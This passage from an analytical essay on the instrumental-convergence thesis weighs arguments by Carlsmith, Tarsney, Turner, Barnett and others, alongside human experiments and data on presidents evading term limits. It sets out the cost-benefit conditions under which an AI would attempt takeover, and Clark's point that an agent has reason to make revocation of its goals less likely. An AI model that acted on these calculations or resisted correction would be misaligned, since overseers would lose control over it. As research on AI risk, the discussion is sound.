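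None of the three is a guarantee. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act over the other. For example, if Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

In an online comment, Gallow says that if Sia settles on a whole plan and sticks to it, she is as likely to prefer any given plan to another as the reverse. This is consistent with the toy case, where continuing could be best with probability 9/10. "Stop" is just as likely to beat "continue and then take outcome A" as to lose to it, and continuing has the advantage only because *k* different plans begin that way. Gallow adds that two biases compete when a plan involves seeking power. They might compete in an attempted coup, for example, which could bring its leader more choices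 later but leaves a great deal to chance.

A simple example shows the size of the bias against chance. Suppose Sia has three acts available. Two lead to known outcomes, and the third is a coin toss between two further outcomes. If the value of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the coin toss is best with probability 7/24, or about 29 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if she chose blindly. The coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single value, so the coin toss is a little less likely to be the best of the three. The bias is real, but it is too small to predict a single choice with confidence.

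Like Thorstad, Gallow denies that agents will pursue whatever would be useful to them, but he stresses the costs of doing so. He says he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. Some people have told him that such costs would be much lower for a superintelligence like Sia. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the objection assumes something about Sia's desires. He seems only partly right. How much Sia minds spending a year on a project depends on her desires, but greater ability could let her finish sooner and reduce the risk of failure whatever she wanted.

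Clark replies that at least one incentive does not depend on how we draw the desires. If a goal takes time to achieve and somebody might revoke it first, the agent can expect to achieve less of it, so it has some reason to make revocation less likely, provided that it sees no benefit in being open to correction. People often do see such a benefit. A patient, for example, may want her doctor to be able to overrule her. Clark also concedes to Gallow that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". For example, a shopkeeper may always have some reason to wish that the town council could not revoke her licence, without ever considering taking over the council.

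### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney finds more support for the thesis than Gallow does, by comparing what an agent could do from different positions. Like Gallow, he considers an agent with random goals. In his simplest sense of power, one position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does, and something more. The agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends what the agent can do in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

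This definition doesn't require us to count outcomes, so it avoids part of the Dreamland problem. An agent that stays outside but can still enter later can get everything Dreamland offers and more. But real choices rarely have this form, because almost everything we do rules something else out.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions could work for every distribution of goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates the tenth will prefer the first position, where it can rule out the one it hates. An agent that cares about only one outcome will prefer the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

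Which position is more useful depends on what the agent wants, and this varies among people too. Someone who would be happy with most lives mainly needs protection against disaster, so savings and a passport may help her more than an army would. A revolutionary who can accept only one kind of society may find the army more useful.

These difficulties largely disappear when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney expects such a chance to tempt most agents that maximize expected utility, unless they already have very good prospects without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. He contrasts this with a world like the present human one, where even the most powerful individuals can't get close to absolute power and trying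 usually carries great risks. If AI agents end up in a world like that, he writes, we may learn "relatively little" from convergence about how they will behave.

This makes human restraint unsurprising but does not quite predict it. The thesis implies little about people with no realistic chance of near-absolute power, so a fair amount of ambition among them would also have been compatible with it. Suppose that 98 per cent of such people would show restraint if the thesis were true, and 99 per cent if it were false. Observing one of them show restraint then multiplies the odds against the thesis by 99/98, an increase of about 1 per cent. Many such observations could add up to meaningful evidence, but only if we knew the two percentages very precisely, and we don't. People who had a good chance of near-absolute power and turned it down would be much stronger evidence.

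Defenders of the thesis can use Tarsney's result to explain why most people don't try to rule the world. They can answer Barnett's argument from history in a similar way, by limiting the thesis to agents strong enough to win easily. With either reply, the argument for catastrophe applies only to systems that could realistically gain near-absolute power, or to many systems that could do so together.

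Tarsney's random agent also cares only about outcomes, so unlike a person, it cannot object to seeking power as such. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it no more likely to dislike power-seeking than to enjoy it. But we know a good deal about people, including that many have scruples. Power in his sense also need not come at anyone's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without dominating the others.

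### How an agent chooses among plans

Some defenders of the thesis try to avoid any assumptions about goals. They argue that most plans that would achieve something very difficult, such as a major scientific advance, are dangerous, so the danger lies in the plans and not in the agent. Turner disputed this in 2026, arguing that convergence always depends partly on an agent's "psychology", meaning anything that affects how it works out what to do next. He does not claim that advanced AI will be safe.

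His example is a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. He can't eat both, but reality doesn't determine which he will choose. In the same way, reality determines how much insisting on safe plans would reduce an agent's chance of success, but not whether the agent will accept that reduction. An agent that always picks the plan most likely to succeed won't accept it, while an agent that first rejects every unsafe plan will, and will fail more often. Even the claim that most successful plans are dangerous needs an assumption about how likely an agent is to arrive at each plan.

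Human restraint supports Turner on this point. If one campaign manager forges ballots and another, with the same opportunity, accepts a lower chance of winning, the difference can't come from the plans available to them. But we can't tell from this example which of the two an AI system would resemble.

One reader replied to Turner that a fact about most plans could still explain what usually happens. Someone who closes a sliding door between two containers of gas will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door very quickly could trap more, but the explanation still works for ordinary doors. People seem to be more like the door with the device, since they carry out very few of the countless harmful plans available to them. The analogy therefore supports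 pessimism about AI systems only if their training gives them nothing that similarly steers them away from harmful plans.

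## How much power people want

The argument from human restraint depends on the premise that most capable people do not seek dominance, and the critics who make it have mostly relied on everyday observation. Psychologists and economists have measured how much people want power, with mixed results. Across many countries, people on average rate power as the least important of ten kinds of value. But in experiments, many people give up a little money to control a stranger's earnings, even though they gain nothing else by it. About a third did so in one experiment, and a large majority did in another. These results make it doubtful that most people want no dominance at all, but it may still be true that most do not seek dominance that requires a large sacrifice or extends over many people.

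### What people say they value

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared the stated values of people in 63 nations. Respondents rated several dozen values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi grouped the values into ten types and averaged the ratings within each. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, though some covered only a city or a group such as factory workers. They also had samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and 19,000 college students from 54.

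Power came last in all three sets. These are the average ratings for five of the ten types, adjusted for the different ways in which nations use the scale:

| Type of value | 13 national samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction (independent thought and action) | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
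| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

The ranking is roughly what the critics would expect, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to dominance. The power score combines four values: social power, authority, wealth and preserving one's public image. Someone who would love to be rich but doesn't want to give orders would get a middling score. The average is also well above "not important", and it could hide large differences between people. An average of 2.35 could mean that nearly everyone rated power at about 2, or that a quarter of people rated it 6 and the rest 1.

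These ratings also reflect final goals more than instrumental ones. A doctor devoted to her patients would probably rate benevolence high and power low, but she might still want to run the hospital so that she could help more of them. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of ambition, and a survey of guiding principles could easily miss it.

People may also understate how much they care about power, because wanting it looks bad. Schwartz and Bardi's explanation of the ranking makes this more likely. They suggest that parents, teachers and leaders discourage the pursuit of power because it often harms other people and disrupts cooperation. In response to the concern about honesty, they report that people in Finland and Israel who tended to present themselves flatteringly did not rate values as more important than others did. The ratings also predict behaviour, including how people vote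 and which occupations they choose.

This is stronger evidence that the ratings capture differences between people than that they get the average right. If nearly everyone understated the importance of power by the same amount, the ratings would still predict how people's behavior differs. But only a large error would change the overall picture. Adding a full point to power's rating in the national samples would move it only from tenth place to eighth, still a point behind self-direction.

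The high rating of self-direction is less universal than the low rating of power. In the black African samples, and among students in Fiji and the Philippines, people rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively attribute the African pattern to large, hierarchical households with little privacy, where independence can disrupt family life. How much people want to run their own lives therefore seems to depend partly on how they live.

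Status consists of respect and deference that others give freely, so someone can want a great deal of it without wanting dominance. *Is Deference the Price of Being Reasonable?*, an article on cooperative groups, cites 2012 research by Anderson and colleagues as evidence that members who end up with low status value the group's respect as much as anyone else. They often have to defer anyway, because the group expects less of their contributions. Other psychologists have objected that the earlier research asked which positions people felt obliged to occupy. A new employee who lets senior colleagues decide everything may still want their esteem and hope to have their jobs one day. So we can't infer that people who accept a low rank would turn down a high one.

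### Keeping a decision in one's own hands

Choices made with money at stake can reveal wishes people would not admit to in a survey. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) developed a method for measuring how much people value the right to make a decision, beyond what the decision earns them. The large majority of subjects placed some value on the right itself.

This could be a desire for power over others or a desire to be free of others' power. In the experiment, a subject who gave up the decision lost influence over someone else's earnings, but also let someone else influence her own. *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2020) quotes Bartling and colleagues acknowledging that their design can't separate these motives.

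João Ferreira and colleagues, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan that tried to separate three motives for keeping control: a desire for independence from others, a desire for power and a desire for self-reliance. Subjects in both countries attached significant value to keeping control, but only self-reliance significantly explained it. In an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, people preferred betting on their own performance in a quiz to betting on a partner's. Pikulina and Tergiman say this could reflect either a liking for control over one's own earnings or a dislike of depending on someone else.

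Other psychologists asked whether people want power in order to influence others or to escape others' influence. In nine studies covering Europe, the United States and India, people who experienced power as autonomy wanted more of it, but experiencing it as influence over others made no such difference. Gaining autonomy reduced the desire for power, while gaining influence did not. M. Ena Inesi and colleagues similarly argue in *Power and Choice* that power over others and choice over one's own affairs both satisfy a need for personal control. According to *It's All About Control*, the Association for Psychological Science's report on their work, people who lack power want more choice, and people with plenty of choice strive less for power.

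These findings support Goal Pursuit, at least for people. If someone wants a promotion mainly so that nobody can tell her how to spend her day, she is seeking power as a means, as the thesis predicts. The findings also suggest why people often stop seeking power early. The same person might be just as happy in a job without a boss, and once she had one, she would have less reason to want anyone else's job.

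But the wish for autonomy can also lead people to seek a lot of power. A prince whose brothers could depose him may conclude that he can only be free of them by controlling them. The participants in these studies presumably faced no comparable threat, so their behaviour shows how much power people want when they can be fairly independent without dominating anyone.

### Paying to control a stranger's earnings

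Pikulina and Tergiman designed an experiment that excludes autonomy as a motive. In it, 288 undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University each played the role of someone who decides for both herself and a partner. By default, both receive $12.30. The player can instead pay a price of up to $2 to set her partner's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. The partner has no say and can't retaliate, so the player is buying a very small amount of dominance.

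She might do this because she wants her partner to have more money, or less. To find out, the experimenters later offered her the same outcomes without the power. Suppose she had paid 50 cents and given her partner $15. She would then choose between $11.80 for herself with $15 for her partner, and $12.30 each. She should choose the first outcome again if she had paid because she wanted her partner to have $15, but if she had paid for the pleasure of deciding, she now has no reason to give up the 50 cents.

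About 28 per cent of the subjects behaved as if they were paying only for the pleasure of deciding. They gave up more than a tenth of their potential earnings to decide for their partners, but gave up nothing to get the same result without the additional power. Including people who also cared about the result, about 36 per cent valued power for its own sake. About 47 per cent would not pay for power or for a change in their partner's earnings.

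The subjects who cared only about power used it inconsistently, giving their partners amounts across almost the whole range. Almost nobody paid merely for power when the decision was how much a charity would receive, or when paying only made a computer choose the partner's earnings at random. Subjects seem to have enjoyed deciding what another person gets, not simply having more options or affecting the world in some way. Pikulina and Tergiman connect this with Ferreira and colleagues' research, which they describe as showing that people won't pay merely to influence the chances of what others receive. This could explain why Ferreira and colleagues found no significant desire for power.

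A later experiment found the desire to be much more common. The economist Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, let 193 undergraduates at the University of Arizona decide how much power to buy. They could spend up to $2 in each of 11 rounds, and the more they spent, the more they could change a partner's earnings. In some rounds they could only raise the earnings, in others only lower them, and in the rest do either. Gidseg sorted them by what they did:

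- 28 per cent bought power at least twice and sometimes raised their partner's earnings but never lowered them.
- 37 per cent raised them at least once and lowered them at least once.
- 10 per cent sometimes lowered them but never raised them.
- 24 per cent bought power once or not at all.

Many participants also paid for control over "points" that had no effect on anyone's earnings, or bought more choices than they used. In a later summary, *Allures of Power Data*, Gidseg reports that 86 per cent of participants showed some desire for power for its own sake.

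Gidseg's 86 per cent is hard to compare with Pikulina and Tergiman's 36 per cent. Gidseg's subjects could spend as little as 5 cents, while Pikulina and Tergiman used steps of 25 cents and so counted anyone who would pay less than that as unwilling to pay. Gidseg's figure also includes everyone who met at least one of several criteria, which gave each subject many chances to qualify. Some students may have bought power out of curiosity or because they had little else to do in the experiment. Gidseg gave them a practice round to satisfy their curiosity. They did not buy less unused power in later rounds, so confusion is probably not the main explanation.

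She also reports that subjects bought more power when it was cheaper, except for those who hardly bought any. This is less striking than it sounds, because subjects could buy more power in the cheaper round without spending more. A dollar let a subject change her partner's earnings by up to 50 cents in either direction in one round and by up to $4 in another, so someone who spent a dollar in each would have bought eight times as much power in the cheaper round.

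### Wanting power, not caring, and avoiding it

Students are an unusual group, but Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, found a similar range of attitudes in a broader sample. They recruited 1,800 people online in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico. Each participant first compared ways of dividing points between two strangers. One option gave both strangers 2,000 points. The second option gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other an amount that the researchers varied from round to round, to look for two divisions that the participant liked equally well. The participant could then pay to choose between those two divisions for two new strangers, or let another participant choose.

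If she likes both divisions equally, choosing between them herself doesn't get her a better result, so anything she pays to choose is a sign that she values the power for its own sake. Of the 1,514 people for whom the researchers could find two such divisions, 41.4 per cent paid to keep the choice, 39.8 per cent were unwilling to pay either way, and 18.8 per cent paid to avoid it. Men and women did not differ, which counts against Pinker's suggestion that a mind developed "along female lines" would lack the desire to dominate.

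The design also makes it easier to tell whether restraint comes from indifference, prudence or scruple. Participants decided in private and had no reason to fear failure or retaliation, so prudence can't explain much of their restraint, apart from an unwillingness to spend the points. The two-fifths who would not pay either way were probably indifferent, at least to power on this scale. Those who paid to avoid the choice may have had a scruple about deciding other people's earnings or simply disliked the responsibility.

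Gidseg found that hardly anyone disliked power, but if her subjects declined to buy it, both players kept the same earnings and nobody had to choose between them. Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants typically had to choose between an equal division and one that favoured a particular stranger, and some may have been glad to let someone else decide. Whether people want power may therefore depend on the kind of decision that comes with it.

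### Ends, means and small stakes

These experiments make it hard to claim that most people want no dominance at all. But a desire for power for its own sake is not evidence for instrumental convergence, which concerns power as a means. Pinker and LeCun could respond that evolution gave many people a taste for controlling others and that a machine need not share it. The experimenters made power useless to isolate that taste, so we can learn little from most of their results about how people behave when power is useful.

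About 19 per cent of the subjects in Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment were an exception. They cared about what their partners earned, and nearly all of them always gave their partners the maximum of $16.30. They were also willing to pay for that result when it came without any additional power. Many of them bought control over a stranger's earnings, when it was offered, as a means to make the stranger better off. This is a small example of people with a generous goal taking the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit.

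Surveys and experiments give different impressions of how much people value money. Wealth is part of Schwartz and Bardi's lowest-ranked type of value, yet nearly half of Pikulina and Tergiman's subjects would not give up 25 cents to control another person's earnings. Both results make sense if people want money mainly for what it buys and so don't think of wealth as a guiding principle. Money would then be a good example of an instrumental goal. Together with the high ratings for self-direction and security, this makes Goal Pursuit plausible for people, as long as "power" is used in its wide sense.

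The findings do not support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but they are weaker evidence against it than the critics might hope. Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants started with only 2,000 points, worth about £1.67, and those who paid for power gave up 8.2 per cent of this on average, or about 14 pence. Someone willing to pay 14 pence to make a decision may still have no wish to run a country. A person with no interest in setting an anonymous stranger's pay might also care a great deal about power that brought fame or the chance to reform a government.

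The experiments give one hint that people value more power more highly. When Pikulina and Tergiman lowered the most a subject could give her partner from $16.30 to $12.30, about as many people wanted power, but they would pay less for it. This might be because they valued a wider choice, or because the smaller range no longer let them do their partner a favour. A difference of four dollars doesn't show whether people would keep wanting more power once they already had a lot.

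None of these researchers selected people for exceptional ability either. Students may be more capable than average in some respects, but Schwartz and Bardi's students gave power almost exactly the same rating as the teachers and national samples did. That is mild evidence against a strong link in either direction between education and the desire for power, but it doesn't test LeCun's claim that the most intelligent people want power less than others do.

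We can therefore restate the premise as the claim that most people will not make large sacrifices for dominance, or seek it over large numbers of people. The surveys fit this claim and the experiments don't contradict it. But restating the premise this way complicates the frequency argument. An agent that wants a little dominance when it requires little sacrifice might want more if it required even less. We would need to know whether its desire would grow with the opportunity, and small purchases in a laboratory can't show us that.

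### The people who want it most

Pikulina and Tergiman claim, much as Perrigo does, that people who value power are more likely than others to seek and attain positions of authority. If they are right, the average person is a poor guide to how governments and large companies behave.

Suppose that one worker in ten strongly wants power and is five times as likely as any other worker to apply for each promotion, and that employers choose among applicants at random. These ambitious workers would then make up about 36 per cent of junior managers, 74 per cent of the managers above them and 93 per cent of those at the third level. Their share would rise at each level even if employers did not favour them, because most of the others would not apply.

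People who want power may also use it differently. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that participants who would pay more for power gave less weight to equality when dividing points between strangers. They were also more favorable to rule by strong leaders or the army, less likely to call democracy a good system, and higher in social dominance orientation, which measures how much people approve of some groups ranking above others. These are correlations between attitudes and small payments, so they don't show that such people would abuse power in office.

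Gidseg's results suggest that some people seek control over others because they want to help them, although such control is still a form of dominance. Her more agreeable subjects tended to spend more on power, and almost three times as many people used it only to raise their partner's earnings as used it only to lower them.

The ambitious minority's influence depends on how much more likely its members are to compete. If they were only 1.2 times as likely as others to apply, they would hold about 14 per cent of the posts at the second level instead of 74 per cent. The experiments measured what people would pay within a single session, not how they pursued their careers, so they don't establish which figure is more realistic.

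## Whether lack of opportunity explains the restraint

People may refrain from seeking power because they don't want it, or because they would probably fail to get it. Most people have no realistic way to rule a country, let alone the world, so their restraint could be mostly prudence. If it is, defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that people would behave differently if power were easier to get. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power supports this reply.

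The best test of this reply is how people behave when trying to gain or keep power takes little effort or risk. About a third of presidents who reach their term limit try to stay in office, and outside the strongest democracies about half do. Opportunity therefore seems to matter a great deal to ambitious people, though these figures are weak evidence about people who never sought office.

### The billion-dollar cheque

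Carlsmith's 2021 report addresses the objection from human restraint. He accepts that people don't always seem to want much power beyond what they need to survive, and that whether an agent seeks power depends on its goals and circumstances as well as its ability to plan. But he denies that this undermines the thesis. Most people are about as capable as those around them, have limited time, face laws and social pressure, and object on ethical grounds to many ways of gaining power. He thinks almost all of them would still seek some kinds of power if they could get and keep it easily. For example, few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low for the effort, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

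The example shows that people's behaviour is a poor guide to how much they want something that is hard to get. The same person can ignore the company and collect the cheque while wanting a billion dollars equally in both cases. Gallow did not try to become a billionaire because it would take time and he might fail, and neither reason would stop him from crossing the street for the cheque.

But collecting the cheque gives a person resources, not rule over anyone, so the example supports Goal Pursuit only in the wide sense of "power". To learn about dominance, we would have to replace the cheque with a button that makes whoever presses it the permanent ruler of her country. The walk would be just as short, but some people would stay where they are because they would hate the job, and others because they think nobody should have it. We don't know how many. More than half of Gomez-Martinez and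 Herz's participants would not pay to decide strangers' earnings, but the chance to rule a country might tempt many of them.

A footnote in Carlsmith's report discusses murder, a case closer to dominance. The researcher Ben Garfinkel had suggested to him that people rarely consider murdering anyone, perhaps because others have successfully taught them not to. Carlsmith answers that murder seldom serves people's goals, partly because they object to it and partly because of other constraints. He expects people to consider it much more often where it would regularly serve their goals, as it might for sociopaths in violent and lawless surroundings. But a sociopath in a lawless place has neither moral scruples nor fear of punishment, so we can't tell from his behaviour which of the two restrains everyone else.

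### When an attempt is worth making

Carlsmith later called his discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of the 2021 report, although he pointed out that the example of the billion-dollar company was already about costs and benefits. He gave a fuller account in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). It concerns an AI system that is deciding whether to take over the world, but he also applies it to smaller bids for power and illustrates it with people. The agent compares its best plan for gaining power with the best option that doesn't involve gaining it. Five things matter:

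- *B*, how good the best peaceful option is
- *W*, how good it would be to succeed
- *L*, how good or bad it would be to try and fail
- *c*, how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- *p*, how likely the agent thinks it is to succeed

Carlsmith doesn't combine these in a formula, but he assumes that the agent weighs them roughly as expected values. If the agent bears the cost *c* whether or not it succeeds, an attempt is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*. As long as success is better than failure, the attempt beats the peaceful option when

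*p* > (*B* − *L* + *c*)/(*W* − *L*)

Some invented numbers show how differently this can turn out:

| Agent | *B* | *W* | *L* | *c* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general with a good career, who would be shot if his coup failed | 100 | 150 | −200 | 20 | 91% |
| A president who asks a court to let him run again | 100 | 150 | 90 | 0 | 17% |
| A mathematician who would hate to rule | 100 | 80 | −200 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
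| A campaign manager who refuses to forge ballots | 100 | 150 | 90 | 60 | No chance is high enough |

If each of them had a 10 per cent chance of success, all four would hold back, and an observer would see the same restraint in each. If the chance rose to 95 per cent, the general and the president would act and the other two would not. The mathematician prefers staying at her desk to either outcome of an attempt, so she would not act at any odds. The campaign manager would like to win, but she dislikes forgery more than she values victory. When success is certain, *L* no longer matters, and an agent acts whenever *W* − *c* is greater than *B*. Prudence is then no longer a reason for restraint, but indifference and scruple still are. According to the reply from prudence, most people are like the general.

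People can also bid for power because their peaceful option has become worse. If the general expects to go to prison unless he acts, *B* might fall from 100 to −100. The chance of success he needs then drops from 91 to 34 per cent, although he is no more ambitious than before.

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about 10 million dollars. She has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Suppose she values her present life at 100, a rich life in hiding at 120 and getting caught at −100, and that her dislike of lying and stealing takes 10 off the value of trying. She would need a 95 per cent chance of success to go ahead. At even odds, she would do so only if she valued the life in hiding at more than 320. A decent job and the fear of prison would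 restrain her even if she had no scruples.

### Small gains and damaged prizes

Even when power would help an agent, the gain may be too small to justify the risk. Carlsmith discusses a version of Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its paperclip count, but needs to make only one paperclip. Suppose the machine is already 99.9 per cent sure the paperclip exists, and ruling the world would make it completely sure. If a failed takeover would destroy the paperclip, then *B* is 0.999, *W* is 1 and *L* is 0, so the machine needs a better than 99.9 per cent chance of success for a takeover to be worthwhile. Carlsmith observes that a 1 per cent risk of failure would make the plan much less appealing. Many people may similarly have little reason to risk what they have for high office, because they are fairly content and would gain only slightly from it.

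*W* also has to be the value of the power actually available. Carlsmith compares a peaceful, flourishing kingdom with the same kingdom after a nuclear attack. Someone might want the first, but if he can take it only by destroying it, he will get the second. Dictators face a milder version of this problem when the fighting ruins the economy or leaves them with subjects who hate them.

A person's other goals can also outweigh what they would gain from power. Carlsmith imagines a man who wants only to spend the next week with his family and to make a single paperclip. Taking over the world would let him check the paperclip more thoroughly, but he would have to leave his family for a month, so he stays home.

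Few people make calculations like these. Someone who goes out for coffee doesn't usually consider seizing the government to make sure they get it. Carlsmith thinks such a plan may not occur to us partly because it would be too bad to be worth considering. But an agent can also overlook a plan it would have chosen, like a sociopath who would feel no guilt about robbing his elderly neighbour but never thinks of it. People also make plans they don't carry out, such as going to the gym every day. Some restraint may therefore come from a lack of imagination or persistence, neither of which shows that a person wouldn't want the power.

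According to Carlsmith, the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover simplifies the system's incentives by assuming that the system could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is easy, the system can ignore the risk of failure, and if it has many methods to choose from, it can find one that it doesn't object to. Without that assumption, he thinks, the incentives are much less clear. He also points out that societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

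### Why trade usually beats war

Barnett has a rival explanation of why powerful agents mostly leave each other alone. In a July 2024 reply to Carlsmith, he argued that a takeover could be easy and still not be worth attempting, because the agent might do better by making deals. An AI system that wanted paperclips could sell its services and use the money to buy an enormous number. In his collected comments, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he predicts that AI systems with their own goals would seek legal rights, get jobs and trade, and that people might well be better off as a result.

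He bases this on the economic theory of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that, under very broad conditions, two rational states have some settlement that both would prefer to a risky and costly fight. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100. The stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the stronger country and 30 − 10 = 20 to the weaker. Both would do better than war under any division that gives the stronger country between 60 and 80. This range is 20 wide because war would cost the two countries 20 in total.

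Neither country has to care about the other for this to work. Barnett stresses that economists commonly model people as sharing no goals with strangers, and model firms and countries in much the same way, yet these models rarely predict that war is normal.

Fearon's theory also complicates the break-even calculation, which treated the peaceful option as fixed. If the stronger country's chance of winning rises from 70 to 95 per cent, the value of war to it rises from 60 to 85. But the weaker country now expects to lose more by fighting than it could gain, so it would rather concede the land than go to war. The stronger country's peaceful option therefore improves too. Barnett makes the same point about takeover in general, arguing that its benefits relative to compromise can shrink as it gets easier.

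Peace on such terms may not be worth much to the weaker side. In the example, its share of the land falls from between 20 and 40 to between 0 and 15, and it accepts because it would lose a war. A shopkeeper who pays a gang not to break his windows makes a similar deal. So the theory can explain why agents rarely fight for dominance, but the stronger side may still get much of what dominance would bring because everyone knows it could win.

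*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, used instrumental convergence to argue that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. In April 2024, Barnett used the theory against Dung in the comments on Leong's forum post about the paper, which has the same title (2024). He repeated his argument from history, this time citing large countries that do not try to conquer the world, and attributed their restraint to the costs of war, not to moral constraints. He also anticipated the answer that no human group is strong enough. He wrote that we can always pick out a set of people who together control more than 99 per cent of the world's wealth and resources, and that they could rule the world if they united.

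Dung answered that a single, coordinated human agent with enough power and no concern for anyone else's freedom or welfare would plausibly try to take control. He found it hard to predict what would happen if the agent were less coordinated or cared a little about others.

I think Barnett's example supports the lack-of-opportunity explanation more than he intends. None of these wealthy people could take over alone. To do it together, they would have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other to share the proceeds, so they too may lack an opportunity.

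### Misjudged odds, broken promises and idle landlords

Fearon thinks rational states might still fight for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength and determination and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to make each other credible promises. Powell (2006) lists a third possibility that Fearon considered, a prize that the parties can't divide, such as a throne.

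In the comments on Leong's post, Wei Dai raised versions of the first two. He thinks economists are still fairly confused about why wars happen, so he sees no strong argument for deferring to their models. In his example, an AI faction puts its chance of winning a war at 99 per cent, while the humans put theirs at 50 per cent. If the two sides are dividing a total of 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting, the AI faction will demand at least 89 and the humans at least 40. These demands total 129, so no division can satisfy both. A deal becomes possible only if their combined losses from fighting reach 49.

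Barnett agreed that such a war was plausible, but not that it was the default. He replied that people already misjudge each other's strength, yet at any given time the vast majority are not in a war zone. Wei Dai answered that people have a long record of human wars to learn from, but would judge a new kind of opponent much less accurately.

He thought that countries' inability to make credible promises was perhaps a more likely cause of war. Suppose a country has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 5 per cent chance in ten years. If the disputed land is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, fighting now is worth 30 to the country on average. It would rather have a permanent share worth 40. But in ten years its rival could demand all the land, and resisting would then cost more than the country could expect to gain. If the land matters mainly for the distant future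 and nobody can enforce the agreement, the weakening country does better to fight now, even if it has no wish to dominate its rival.

Wei Dai also worried about groups that consume a lot and produce little, because other people have often killed or dispossessed them. He cited landlords after communist takeovers. Trade gives people a reason to leave a baker alone, because they would have less bread if they drove her out. But if tenants drive out a landlord who only collects rent, they still have the harvest and no longer pay rent. Barnett's argument from trade is therefore weakest for groups that have nothing to sell.

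The two also disagreed about how much peace depends on empathy. Wei Dai thought that empathy must contribute. Barnett objected that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common. He suggested that people may fight less now because they are richer, older on average and more dependent on distant trade, though he had little confidence in any of these explanations. Wei Dai replied that without empathy there would probably have been even more wars, both then and now. Both could be right, because if empathy stayed the same, it can't explain why war became rarer, but it may have prevented many wars throughout.

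### Presidents who are due to leave

Presidents approaching a term limit have a much better opportunity to seek power than most people, because they already run the government. If they ask a court to let them stay and lose, they may just leave on the day they would have left anyway. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) studied how often presidents try to stay in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*. They traced 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 to 2019, according to the University of Virginia School of Law, where Versteeg teaches. In a passage quoted in Democracy Digest's *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*, they report that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay. Two-thirds of those succeeded, so roughly two in nine of the whole group overstayed. Excluding the strongest democracies,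 about half tried.

Some leaders persuaded courts to reinterpret term limits in their favour, and others introduced a new constitution and claimed that it restarted the count. Vladimir Putin relied on a loyal successor. He endorsed Dmitry Medvedev for president, served as a powerful prime minister under him for four years, and could then return for two more terms, which had meanwhile been extended to six years each (Defense One, 2020). Only about 5 per cent of attempts to evade term limits involved illegally delaying or cancelling an election.

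This fits Carlsmith's point about agents with many methods to choose from. A scruple about one method does little to limit someone's power if it doesn't rule out the others. A president who would never cancel an election, whether out of scruple or fear of the reaction, can often find a lawyer to suggest another way to keep power.

The president in the table would try to stay in power if his chance of success were above 17 per cent, and two-thirds of real attempts succeeded. But presidents with good prospects were probably more likely to try, so those who left quietly might have failed more often if they had tried.

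Presidents are an unusual group, since most have spent years competing for power. The study's main figures also leave out presidents who died, resigned or fell from power before their term ended. So the one-third figure is not the share of people, or even of all presidents, who would overstay if they could. Overstaying is also much less than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. A president who wins another election after changing the rules may have many willing supporters, and he rules one country rather than all of humanity.

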